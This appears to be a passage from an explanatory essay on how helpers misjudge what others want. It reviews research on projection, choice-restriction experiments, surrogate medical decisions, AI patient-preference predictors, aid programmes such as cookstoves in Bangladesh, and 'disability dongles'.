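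A student writing to Tom had no way of asking him what he wanted, but people who buy presents often can ask, and some ignore the answer. Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn, in *Give Them What They Want* (2011), found that recipients were more grateful for presents they had asked for, while givers expected them to appreciate unrequested presents just as much. The givers overestimated how thoughtful it would seem to choose something themselves. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies, so other researchers need to confirm this result.

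If it holds, the giver's mistake differs slightly from the one Tom's advisers made. A giver can depart from her sister's wish list without assuming that her sister shares her taste in lamps. She may know exactly which lamp her sister wants and be wrong only about how much her sister would like a surprise. She may also want to be the person who thought of the gift.

### When one's own taste is good evidence

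The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that projection can be perfectly rational, because people who know nothing about a stranger can still draw on what they know about themselves. He thought researchers had been too quick to call the habit a bias. In a 1931 study that Ahn and colleagues mention, students who had cheated more in an exam also thought that more of their fellow students had cheated. This would happen even if every student were reasoning well, although it looks like self-deception.

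Suppose a woman has no idea how many people like coriander, and considers every proportion from none to all equally likely. She then tastes it and likes it. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should now estimate that two-thirds of people like it. Someone who starts with the same assumption and dislikes it should estimate one-third. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, each in the direction of the person's own taste, though neither person has made a mistake.

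Their own tastes should matter much less once they know about other people's. If both learn that only 2 of 10 randomly chosen people like coriander, the woman who likes it should estimate that 31 per cent of people do, and the one who doesn't should estimate 23 per cent. Dawes's argument therefore supports projection as a first guess, but it also implies that a reasonable person should quickly give it up after learning what others like.

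In a 1987 study that Ahn and colleagues describe, Stephen Hoch asked people about their consumer preferences, then had them predict the answers of the average American, the average fellow student or their own spouse. The more they relied on their own answers, the more accurate their predictions were. Hoch concluded that "if subjects were to project less, predictive accuracy could actually decrease".

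This is a serious defence, and it fits the fact that most people, by definition, have majority tastes. If 70 per cent of guests at a party like wine and 30 per cent don't, and each guest pours a drink for a random stranger according to their own taste, they will get it right 58 per cent of the time, which is better than tossing a coin. A host who knew the proportions and poured wine for everybody would be right 70 per cent of the time.

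But projection gives the wrong drink to 30 per cent of the guests who like wine and 70 per cent of those who don't. It can therefore be a good policy on average and a bad one for anybody with unusual wants, though pouring wine for everybody is even worse for them. Hoch's result also concerned predictions people made without better evidence, so it gives a helper no reason to keep guessing when she can ask the other person.

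### Imagining and asking

People who want to project less are usually told to put themselves in the other person's place. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They asked some participants to adopt another person's perspective before judging, for example, someone's feelings from a photograph, whether someone was lying, or which activities their spouse would enjoy. Most people expected this to make them more accurate.

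Participants who imagined the other person's perspective relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. If anything, they did slightly worse overall, and they sometimes felt more confident. In the final experiment, which compared imagining the other person's perspective with talking to them, only talking improved accuracy.

People learned something by asking, and effort and goodwill were no substitute. Someone who tries hard to picture her husband's ideal weekend can use only what she already knows about him, and she may become more confident in a wrong answer. Hoch's result and this one can both be true because telling people to set their own tastes aside takes away some real evidence, and only new information about the other person reliably makes up for it.

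The experiments mostly concerned feelings, opinions and preferences, not the goals behind a particular action. Asking also works only when the person can answer and has no reason to hide the truth, which may not be true of a frightened patient or a villager hoping for a well. When a visitor is choosing between the window and the fire, one question is enough to find out what they want.

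## Experiments on restricting other people's choices

Someone who misjudges what another person wants can do more harm if they also control that person's options. A host who opens the curtains for a guest who wanted the fire still leaves him free to choose his chair, but a host who controlled the options could make the same mistake and take the other chair away. Economists have studied how people use this kind of control in experiments where one participant decides which options a stranger may choose from.

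### Payments today or in six months

In the summer of 2018, Ambuehl and colleagues asked 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne to act as choice architects. Each architect saw three options that combined a payment today with a payment in six months. The more an option paid today, the less it paid in total. The architect then decided which of the three options to make available to a stranger, the chooser, and had to leave at least one.

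This is one of the menus, with the share of architects who removed each option:

| Option | Today | In six months | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

Across four such menus, architects removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. Each extra euro an option would cost the chooser raised the chance of removal by about 3 percentage points. But 38 per cent of the architects never removed anything from these menus.

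An architect could give her opinion without removing an option. She could write the chooser a message, or click a button to put a red asterisk beside an option and tell him that an earlier participant advised against it. Her pay didn't depend on what she let him have. Removing an option also couldn't spare him a struggle with temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available and received the highest-ranked one she had left in.

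In 65 per cent of the cases where architects restricted the chooser's options, they said the smaller set was better for him. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." In about a quarter of the cases, they said it was worse for him. Spite can't explain much of this, since only nine architects were spiteful in a separate test, where they could cut another chooser's pay at no cost to themselves. Some may have misunderstood the question.

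Ambuehl and colleagues also checked whether architects simply enjoyed being in control. They replaced the later payment with an experimental currency, paid the same day, whose exchange rate only the chooser knew, so architects had no grounds for thinking the chooser had the wrong priorities. The share of rounds in which architects restricted the chooser and called it helpful fell from 26 to 12 per cent, so disapproval of impatience seems to explain much of why they restricted choosers.

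### Three ways to decide for a stranger

An architect who wants to do the chooser good needs a view of how patient he would be if left alone (c) and how patient it would be best for him to be (u). The difference is his mistake, m = u − c. She knows neither number, and Ambuehl and colleagues considered three ways she might arrive at them:

- An **informed planner** knows how people in general choose and what mistakes they make, and takes no account of her own habits. Economists often assume that policymakers are like this.
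- A **mistakes-projective paternalist** assumes that others make the mistakes she makes. She is like a man who can't stop eating biscuits once he has opened the packet, and so hides them from his guests.
- An **ideals-projective paternalist** acts as if others share her ideals, or ought to. She is like someone who has never cared for biscuits and doesn't see why her guests should have any.

These explanations predict different relationships between what architects choose for themselves and what they allow others. An architect's own choice is also her ideal minus her mistake, so a patient choice suggests that she has high ideals, makes few mistakes, or both. The impatient architects should be the strictest if architects project their mistakes, and the patient ones if they project their ideals. A planner's own patience should make no difference to how strict she is. Ambuehl and colleagues assume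 that people with higher ideals don't also make much bigger mistakes, since the reasoning would fail if they did.

Several days before the laboratory session, the architects answered online questions that measured their own patience, such as whether they would rather have €8 that day or €10 some months later. Among architects who ever restricted anyone, the most patient allowed choosers about €1 less today than the least patient did, when the most that any menu offered was €6. This supports ideals projection. Patient architects were no more likely to intervene, however. When every architect had to pick a single option for the chooser, those who had never removed an option showed much the same pattern as the rest. They had similar opinions about what was good for the chooser but were unwilling to enforce them.

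The informed planner could still describe some architects if they were trying to protect choosers from the lure of immediate cash. Many economists think people give too much weight to what they can have immediately, a tendency called present bias. To test whether concern about this bias explained the restrictions, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments in some menus by a week. Those menus offered no immediate money, so an architect who worried about present bias should have restricted them less.

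The delay made architects more patient for themselves, by about €0.31, and they expected it to make choosers more patient too. Yet they allowed choosers €0.10 less early money than before, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have disapproved of impatience whether or not there was any immediate temptation.

### Telling interveners what the person wants

Unlike the architects in Cologne, who had to guess what a stranger wanted, the participants in *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) were told. The researchers recruited 8,004 Americans to resemble the general population and paired each with an online worker who was about to choose between $4 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of $10 and nothing. The worker was wrong about the odds and was going to take the gamble. The participants knew that he would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true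 odds.

Half the participants could take away the worker's choice and give him the $4. The others could tell him the true odds and let him choose. He would end up with the $4 either way, but the participants treated the two interventions very differently:

| Why the worker was wrong | Took away his choice | Told him the odds |
|---|---|---|
| He had miscalculated | 33.5% | 85.9% |
| He had received false information | 30.0% | 87.5% |

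Taking away the worker's choice was means paternalism in a very favourable case, since participants knew his goal and knew that he was about to miss it. Two-thirds of them still declined to do it. Whether the mistake was his own fault made little difference, and Republicans decided much as other participants did.

Someone who declined may have respected the worker's freedom, or may have thought the gamble was better for him. Bartling and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 6,033 people, in which some participants had to assign him one of the two options. About 70 per cent gave him the $4. The other 30 per cent gave him the gamble, although they knew he wouldn't want it if he understood it. The gamble pays $5 on average, so they may have thought it the better deal. People who liked taking risks were more likely to assign it, which suggests that some chose according to their own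 preferences.

In the same experiment, 35.4 per cent took away the worker's choice when they could, and 82.5 per cent told him the odds when they could. Bartling and colleagues used these figures to estimate how many people hold different views:

- 35.4 per cent would give him what he wants even if they have to take away his choice.
- 34.4 per cent would give him what he wants, but only if he keeps his choice. This is the 69.8 per cent who assigned the $4 minus the 35.4 per cent who took away his choice.
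- 17.5 per cent would not even tell him the odds, apparently because they think the gamble is better for him.
- 12.7 per cent would tell him the odds although they would not have picked the $4 for him.

These are estimates, because each participant made only one decision, which can't reveal a complete set of views. Some of the 17.5 per cent may have not intervened out of indifference. Still, the comparison shows that many people who want to help will inform someone but won't choose for him.

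People whose choices are restricted seem to feel similarly. In *Paternalistic interventions*, Bartling and Srinivasan (2025) studied both sides in a large American sample. A chooser picked between two bonuses, one described so obscurely that he might take the smaller by mistake. A choice architect could either tell him which was larger or override his choice. Choosers wanted to be informed more than they wanted to be overruled, and architects were more willing to inform than to overrule. Some versions gave choosers a right to refuse, which made them more willing to accept an intervention.

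### When neither person wants what the intervener imposes

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) varied what choice architects and choosers knew. In the larger of his two experiments, 600 students acted as architects, who could impose an option on a chooser deciding between a safe sum and a lottery. The lottery had a 20 per cent chance of paying nothing but was worth €1 more than the safe sum on average. 22 per cent of architects imposed an option when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, but under 8 per cent did when he knew them exactly. So most architects who intervened stopped when they could no longer use the chooser's ignorance as an excuse.

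For another chooser, Grossmann told the architects which option he would prefer if he knew the odds. An architect who wanted only to assist him could simply have imposed that one. To measure how far they did so, he used a formula for how good an architect considers each option:

W = φU + (1 − φ)V

U is 1 if the architect prefers the option herself and 0 if she doesn't, and V is defined the same way for the chooser. The weight φ (phi) is 0 if she considers only his preference and 1 if she considers only her own. Among architects who intervened, Grossmann estimated φ at 0.43 when they knew what the chooser wanted and 0.29 when they had to guess. Both estimates are imprecise, so knowing the chooser's preference may not have made architects give more weight to their own. But there is no sign that it made them set their own preference aside.

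The architects' own preferences don't explain everything either. Among architects who intervened, 43 of the 54 who shared the chooser's preference for the safe sum gave it to him, but only 12 of the 23 who shared his preference for the lottery gave him the lottery. The other 11 imposed an option that neither of them wanted.

These architects can't have been projecting a taste for safety, because they didn't have one. Grossmann suggests that some options look more respectable than others, or that architects would feel guilty if their intervention left the chooser with nothing. This group had only 23 people, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, an intervener can know what someone wants, want the same thing herself, and still act on a different standard.

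The architects were much more willing to give information. About 80 per cent told an uninformed chooser the odds, whether or not they could also choose for him. Of the 290 who could do both, 54 withheld the odds, and 13 of these then imposed an option, compared with 15 of the 236 who informed him. Grossmann estimates that about 3 per cent of architects withheld information to give themselves a reason to intervene. The estimate rests on a correlation, and some of these architects may instead have thought that the odds would confuse him.

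People who are given time to think do not seem to get the same freedom from others. In *Protection from oneself?*, an essay critical of paternalism, Grossmann (2026) describes a later experiment of his with a representative American sample. Choosers could open boxes containing $20 each, but one box held a "bomb" that wiped out all their winnings. Architects could limit how many boxes a chooser opened, make him wait a day before deciding, or do both. About 40 per cent did both, and architects who imposed the wait did not allow more boxes than those who didn't.

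### Misjudging the stranger, or disagreeing with him

The definition of ideals-projective paternalism covers two kinds of architect. One removes the €4 option because she assumes that the chooser would rather save, as she would. She is projecting, and if she is wrong, someone could correct her by telling her what he wants. The other knows that he would rather have the money now and thinks he shouldn't. She is an ends paternalist, and to change her mind, someone would have to argue with her about patience.

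Ambuehl and colleagues found good evidence of mistakes about the chooser. The least patient architects expected unrestricted choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects expected. The restrictions were also more closely related to these expectations than to the architects' own patience. Architects who thought choosers were already patient restricted them more. This makes sense if an architect thinks hardly anyone will miss the options she removes, but it would be a strange way to prevent impatience.

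Patient and impatient architects expected their restrictions to affect about the same share of choosers, but the patient architects' restrictions affected a larger share. Among those who restricted at all, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people they would constrain, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. Most architects overestimated the number.

Some of this could be sensible guesswork. By Dawes's argument, an architect who knows only her own tastes should expect others to be somewhat like her. But she should also use better evidence when she has it. Ambuehl and colleagues found that telling participants what other people had chosen reduced neither the false expectations nor the projection of ideals. They tested this with only 100 additional participants, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

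The architects took some account of what choosers said about themselves. In four further rounds, each chooser had described himself as patient or impatient, and as happy with this or often regretting his decisions. Architects allowed an impatient chooser about €0.31 more today if he was happy than if he had regrets. But even an impatient chooser who was happy that way could take only about €3.45 today on average, from a menu that offered up to €5. These architects weren't assuming he shared their patience, because he had told them he didn't. Some may have thought €5 now and €1 later was a bad choice for anybody, when he could have had €15 by waiting.

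So both kinds of architect probably took part. The architects' false expectations were clearly a mistake by their own standards, since they constrained more people than they intended to. The restrictions on people who were content to be impatient look more like a sincere opinion about what is good for those people. An architect with that opinion may be right, but she is not helping the chooser pursue a goal he has.

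### Small sums and real policies

Little was at stake in these experiments. An architect could take a few euros of early money from someone she would never meet, at no cost to herself. To see whether the results applied more widely, Ambuehl and colleagues asked 403 participants about taxes on alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks in Switzerland, and about limits on short-term loans in Germany. They chose Switzerland for the taxes because the participants lived in Germany and would not have to pay them.

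Participants who had restricted choosers more also supported these policies more, though the relationship was fairly weak. On a scale from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour), average support fell by 0.11 for each extra euro that a participant had let choosers take today.

Support also depended on the participants' own habits. Smokers supported the tobacco tax less than non-smokers did, by 0.88 points, and frequent binge drinkers were less supportive of the alcohol tax. If people projected their mistakes, smokers who wished they could stop should have wanted to protect the Swiss from cigarettes. The answers fit ideals projection better, though smokers may dislike tobacco taxes anywhere out of sympathy for other smokers. In a follow-up survey of Americans, the same pattern appeared clearly for alcohol taxes and compulsory retirement saving, but not for sugary drinks or loans.

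These comparisons make it less likely that the architects were only playing a game. They don't show how people behave when an intervention is serious, because supporting a tax in another country also costs the supporter nothing. Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to intervene. The architects intervened more when the chooser had more to lose, but the most he could lose was €10. A doctor who thinks that Bob will die without a feeding tube has much stronger reasons than the architects had, both to override him and to leave the decision to him.

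The choosers' reasons may also matter more outside the laboratory. Only about 8 per cent of participants picked the least patient option for themselves, so removing it usually changed nothing. A ban on expensive short-term loans may also affect few people, but one of them may need the loan to pay rent due on Friday. The architects in Cologne could not find out whether a chooser was in that position. Ambuehl and colleagues hope to repeat the work with doctors and policymakers, who make such decisions for a living and can often ask the people concerned.

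## Surveys and field studies: patients, aid recipients and disabled users

The choice architects in Cologne misjudged people they had never met. Helpers who know the people they are helping, such as a husband of forty years or a charity that has worked in the same villages for decades, should do much better. Researchers have compared what such helpers thought people wanted with what those people said or did. They have studied medicine especially closely, because many patients can't speak for themselves when the most serious decisions come up.

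### Relatives who decide for a patient

When a patient can't make her own decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, such as a relative or someone she chose in advance. They ask the surrogate to use *substituted judgment*, which means making the choice she would have made. A surrogate who does this is trying to assist her, rather than to benefit her by picking the treatment that seems best for her.

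An unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate has correctly predicted what treatment she would want, so researchers test surrogates with imaginary cases. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2007) quotes one in which a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Patients say what treatment they would want in such a case, and surrogates separately predict their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Those whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

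A percentage like this can make surrogates look better than they are. In a later study of strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs considered several choices, including these three:

| Choice | Pairs who agreed | Patients who wanted the less popular option | Surrogates who predicted this correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 5 (no treatment) | 1 |
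| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 19 (the procedure) | 2 |
| A randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 43 (the trial) | 9 |

Almost everybody wanted the drug rather than no treatment, so a surrogate could do well by predicting that any patient would want it. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

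Kappa is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the first row, 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug and 97.5 per cent of surrogates predicted it. Patients and their surrogates agreed 96.0 per cent of the time, but randomly matched pairs would have agreed 95.1 per cent of the time. So kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, which is poor.

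A doctor who had never met these patients could have guessed what most of them wanted. Patients with unusual wishes most needed a surrogate, but their surrogates usually got those wishes wrong.

### Why relatives get it wrong

Projection seems to be part of the explanation. In 2001 Angela Fagerlin and colleagues reported that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. At least two later studies found the same pattern. Marks and Arkes (2008) found that when surrogates for seriously ill patients predicted wrongly, their predictions often matched their own wishes. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, because a surrogate choosing between two answers could easily pick the one he would want for himself even without projecting. Chance is a less plausible explanation for Fagerlin's result.

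Asking people works better than imagining their point of view, but Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were not significantly more accurate than those who had not. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, earlier research suggests that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. This is worrying if surrogates become more confident without becoming more accurate.

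Some evidence does suggest that discussing a patient's preferences helps surrogates predict them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, includes a study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs in which surrogates predicted considerably better if the pair had discussed the patient's preferences. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. The benefit may depend on what people talk about. For example, a woman who tells her son that she doesn't want to end up on machines hasn't told him whether she would accept a machine for a week.

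Some surrogates choose what they think is best for the patient instead of trying to predict her choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. A son who agrees to a feeding tube that he knows his mother would refuse puts her well-being above her wishes, as Bob's doctor would if she operated on him. This isn't projection, because he knows what his mother wants.

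The patients' answers aren't a perfect standard either. Changing the default text on an advance directive, a form in which people record their wishes for future treatment, can change what they ask for. People also find it hard to imagine coping with a disability, and those who expect to refuse treatment if disabled may change their minds once they live with a disability. The studies can show only whether a relative predicted the patient's answers at the time, so a daughter who contradicts her father's questionnaire may still be right about what he would want when the time came.

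### Doctors and what matters to their patients

Doctors can often ask patients what they want, but they may not realise they need to. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), describe Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. She accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer caused trouble. Susan bitterly regrets her operation, but she doesn't complain, so her doctor never learns that he misjudged what she wanted.

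The evidence they cite suggests that many doctors make this mistake. Doctors believed that 71 per cent of breast cancer patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7 per cent of patients said it was. Doctors also believed that 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59 per cent did. These figures cover only top priorities, so a woman outside the 7 per cent might still care a good deal about keeping her breast. But a surgeon who assumed that this came first for most of his patients would give many of them the wrong advice.

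Patients can also choose treatments that don't serve their own ends. In an American study, nearly 90 per cent of patients having an artery widened for stable heart disease thought that the procedure would reduce their risk of a heart attack, although good evidence showed that it wouldn't. Like the man who takes petrol for gin, they were mistaken about the means. Informing patients can change their choices substantially:

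- In a British trial, 48 per cent of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under ordinary care. The figure was 38 per cent among those who received information and an interview about their preferences.
- In a Toronto trial, information about treatments for heart disease reduced the share of patients who preferred surgery from 75 to 58 per cent.

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn want doctors to make a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. They warn against a doctor asking what he would do in her place. In their view, he should start with data on what similar patients care about, then explain the options and watch how this patient responds. If she wants a recommendation, he should check that he has understood her priorities before giving one.

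This is sensible advice. The last step lets the patient correct the doctor, who could otherwise easily attribute his own priorities to the imaginary, fully informed patient. Mulley and Elwyn both had professional ties to organisations that produce or distribute decision aids, but the trials support their claim that information changes what people choose.

Even when patients say what they want, the hospital may not act on it, and better guesses about their wishes wouldn't help them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time.

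### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often don't foresee the decision someone eventually has to make for them, according to the 2025 review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Some researchers therefore want to give surrogates a computer's prediction of what the patient would want as a second opinion.

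*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts a formal proposal that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler made in 2014. They suggested asking large numbers of people about their age, religion, education and attitudes, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model could then predict an unconscious patient's wishes from those of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first version to use machine learning, which Starke and colleagues built using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Their best model was right about 70.6 per cent of the time, roughly as often as human surrogates.

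Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal objected that its predictions, even when correct, might fail to respect the patient because they would be based on what other people wanted. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed a more personal predictor. They would further train a large language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and similar material to estimate what she would have said. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the plan in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, though they haven't yet completed and tested a full version.

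Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personal predictor doesn't escape the objection. She says its answer should match what the patient would have chosen and should rest on evidence of the patient's own values. If people who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films tended to refuse life support after severe brain damage, a model might correctly predict from these habits that a patient would refuse. The prediction would match her choice, but it wouldn't rest on evidence of her values, because her taste in films isn't a reason for refusing treatment.

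This leads Marchegiani to a dilemma:

- If the patient's messages do show what she wanted, her family would do better to read them. Training a model on them discards information about when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking.
- If they don't show what she wanted, the model will still produce an answer. It may sound just like her, and her family may not realise that it is based on patterns among other people.

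Marchegiani would rather use AI to search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them to the family word for word, with dates and context.

Earp and colleagues reply to earlier critics who made a similar point about reasons. They say it helps a family to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, even if nobody understands why. They add that a predictor could also provide evidence, such as a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke, unable to communicate. The family could then decide how much weight to give the email.

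They are right that a correct prediction can help the family do what the patient wanted, whatever it is based on. The party host who announced the last bus helped his guest without any evidence that she wanted to leave, and a good statistical model is based on more evidence than he had. But the family also needs to know when to stop relying on the prediction. If John dreaded being unable to communicate, and a new device would let him communicate, his email gives his family a reason to reconsider that a bare prediction of refusal would not. This also favours Marchegiani's search tool when there is something to find, though the tool can't help the family of a patient who never wrote about illness.

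Families may still want to make the final decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences. The other five wouldn't use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view among the 26 was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny people expensive care.

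Two bioethicists whom Earp and colleagues cite suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. This seems the best use for it, since she can just cross out a wrong guess.

### Stoves that few people bought

In rural Bangladesh, most households cook on homemade clay stoves that burn wood, leaves and crop waste. The World Health Organization has estimated that smoke from such fuels contributes to nearly 50,000 deaths a year in the country. In *Low demand for nontraditional cookstove technologies*, Mobarak, Dwivedi and colleagues (2012) tried to find out why 98 per cent of the rural population still used traditional stoves, even though more than 100 organisations had developed or promoted cleaner ones since the early 1980s.

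They first surveyed women in 2,397 households. Although most of the women thought dirty water and spoiled food were worse, 94 per cent said that indoor smoke was harmful, so ignorance of the danger wasn't the main problem. Asked what they valued most in a new stove, 47 per cent said lower fuel costs, 21 per cent faster cooking and only 9 per cent less smoke.

Mobarak and colleagues then offered stoves to about 2,280 households in 42 villages. One type saved fuel, while the other had a chimney that took smoke out of the kitchen but used about as much fuel as a traditional stove. The researchers explained the health benefits to everyone and randomly assigned each village one type of stove, at either full or half price. Households could place an order, then pay on delivery some weeks later:

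| Stove | Price | Households that ordered | Households that bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-saving | $5.80 | 23.3% | 4.6% |
| Fuel-saving | $2.90 | 48.5% | 16.2% |
| Chimney | $10.90 | 31.4% | 2.0% |
| Chimney | $5.40 | 34.5% | 7.4% |

A charity that relied on the orders would have greatly overestimated how many stoves people would buy. But the purchases don't show that villagers didn't care about smoke, since most households that turned away a stove they had ordered said they didn't have the cash. The fuel-saving stove at full price and the chimney stove at half price cost nearly the same, and about equally few households bought them. This suggests that many people lacked the money on the day, whichever stove they had ordered.

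The person who wanted the stove may also not have been the one who decided whether to buy it. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Demand for Nontraditional Cookstoves in Bangladesh* reports that women, who do most of the cooking, had stronger preferences for improved stoves than men did but lacked the authority to buy them. A household's refusal may therefore reflect what the husband wanted. In the survey, 92 per cent of households had never seen a stove of this kind, so some potential buyers may not have trusted a stranger's account of what it could do.

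Each explanation calls for different help. A family without cash might want to pay in instalments, while a wife without a say in the purchase might want the stove as a gift. If the household mainly wants to spend less on fuel, the designers could make a cheaper stove that burns less wood. Mobarak and colleagues recommend designing for what users value, even when policymakers care more about health. If the stove also burned cleanly, a family that bought it to save money might breathe less smoke too.

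### Asking recipients what aid should do

Mobarak and colleagues also asked the women to choose between sums of cash, from about $0.72 to $7.20, and goods and services such as a stove, a latrine, a well with arsenic-free water, electricity, better schools and free visits to a doctor. As the sum rose, the women gave up the stove more readily than anything else. But the choices were hypothetical, and even the stove seemed more popular in them than it did later, when few households bought one. So the researchers used the answers only to rank what the women wanted, not to estimate how much anyone would pay.

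Donors find it harder to compare a programme that saves lives with one that raises poor people's incomes. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana for GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Respondents valued saving lives, relative to raising incomes, more than GiveWell had assumed. They also gave more weight to saving children under five.

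GiveWell had to make some assumption about this trade-off, and asking the people affected is better than consulting only its own staff. But the questions are strange, and some people may refuse on principle to trade a life for any amount of money. A villager who says that saving a child matters more than cash for a hundred families is also saying what she thinks is right for a community, and she may answer differently if asked what would help her own family.

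### Help that gets in the way

Aid agencies often say they help people help themselves. In *External Assistance to Autonomy*, Ellerman (2025) thinks this is close to a contradiction, because the more directly a helper produces a result, the less the other person does to produce it. Better surveys wouldn't solve this problem. Ellerman describes two ways help can go wrong.

A helper can *override* people's own motives with instructions and rewards. Ellerman compares this to hovering over a maze in a helicopter and using carrots and sticks to drive the person inside towards the exit. She may get out without learning to find her way. A helper can also *undercut* people's motives without meaning to. Ellerman argues that if a charity gives relief for years to anyone who needs it, it weakens their incentive to stop needing it.

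One of his examples is the American railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman, who built a model town for his workers and supplied what he considered the necessities of life. After his workers went on strike in 1894, the reformer Jane Addams compared him to King Lear. She thought he had defined their needs by projecting his own desires, and had overlooked their need to run their own lives. Because he owned the town, his workers couldn't easily ignore him.

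Ellerman proposes helping people indirectly, by changing their circumstances or giving them skills and leaving the rest to them. He borrows an example from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, in which a father has ten minutes to teach his child the meanings of English words. The father could explain a few words, or he could show the child how to use a dictionary, which teaches her no new words during the lesson but lets her look up as many as she likes afterward.

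The argument is strongest in education, where pupils are meant to think for themselves and a teacher can't do that for them. It works less well when someone just wants a job done. A woman with a burst pipe wants a dry kitchen, and a plumber who insists on teaching her to solder puts his own ideal of independence ahead of her aim.

Ellerman claims that long-term relief makes people dependent, but he supports this factual claim mostly with other writers' opinions rather than measurements. It may well be true of some open-ended programmes. But giving people cash also leaves them free to choose their own ends, which is what he wants helpers to do. In Bangladesh, the researchers had already taught every household about the dangers of smoke, but many families still couldn't pay for a stove.

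### Disability dongles

Designers can also misjudge the people they want to help, and disabled people have complained about this for years. In 2019 the disability advocate Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" for a well-meant and elegant but "useless solution to a problem we never knew we had" (Jackson 2019, *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle*). A dongle is an adaptor, and Jackson objects that such devices adapt disabled people to a world that designers could have changed instead. One example is a stair-climbing wheelchair that its makers demonstrated next to a ramp.

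*Disability Dongle* (2022), an essay by Jackson and others on CASTAC's anthropology blog, follows the history of a vibrating shoe called Lechal. Anirudh Sharma, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, began work on it in 2011 at a design workshop in Pune, India, because he wanted to use vibrations to help blind people find their way. On its website, the company pointed out that the white cane had changed little in more than 100 years and presented the shoe as the answer to a problem that few people had thought to tackle.

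Jackson replies that the cane has lasted because it is reliable, fairly cheap and does what its users need. On this view, Sharma took the cane's age as a sign that blind people wanted something better, when it was evidence that they were satisfied. The shoe attracted dozens of news stories but later disappeared from Amazon and Best Buy. Its average score on Amazon, counting only verified ratings and reviews, was 2.5 out of 5. One customer couldn't get it to navigate at all.

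These reviews count against the shoe, but they don't show that blind people had no use for it. Customers complained mainly that it didn't work, and several liked the idea or hoped a later version would be better. A blind person can use a cane to find the kerb in front of her but not to work out which street leads to the station, so she might be happy with her cane and still want directions. To learn whether people wanted directions, Sharma's team would have had to ask which journeys they found difficult, as well as asking about their canes.

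The designers of two later shoes seem to have understood this better. After seeing a neighbour with Parkinson's disease fall over small steps and kerbs, Kevin Pajestka, an Austrian, developed the Innomake shoe with Markus Raffer, who has a visual impairment. The shoe detects obstacles with ultrasound. Their company says that disabled people took part in every stage of the work. The Japanese company Ashirase, which grew out of Honda, held sessions with blind and partially sighted people while developing a navigation device worn inside a shoe.

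Jackson isn't satisfied by this. A company that has already decided to make a shoe chooses whom to consult, what to ask and which answers to use. The people it consults can improve the shoe, but they can't easily tell the company to make something else. Jackson has also learned to be wary of designers who say "Thank you for your feedback", because they go on to treat a disabled expert as just another user.

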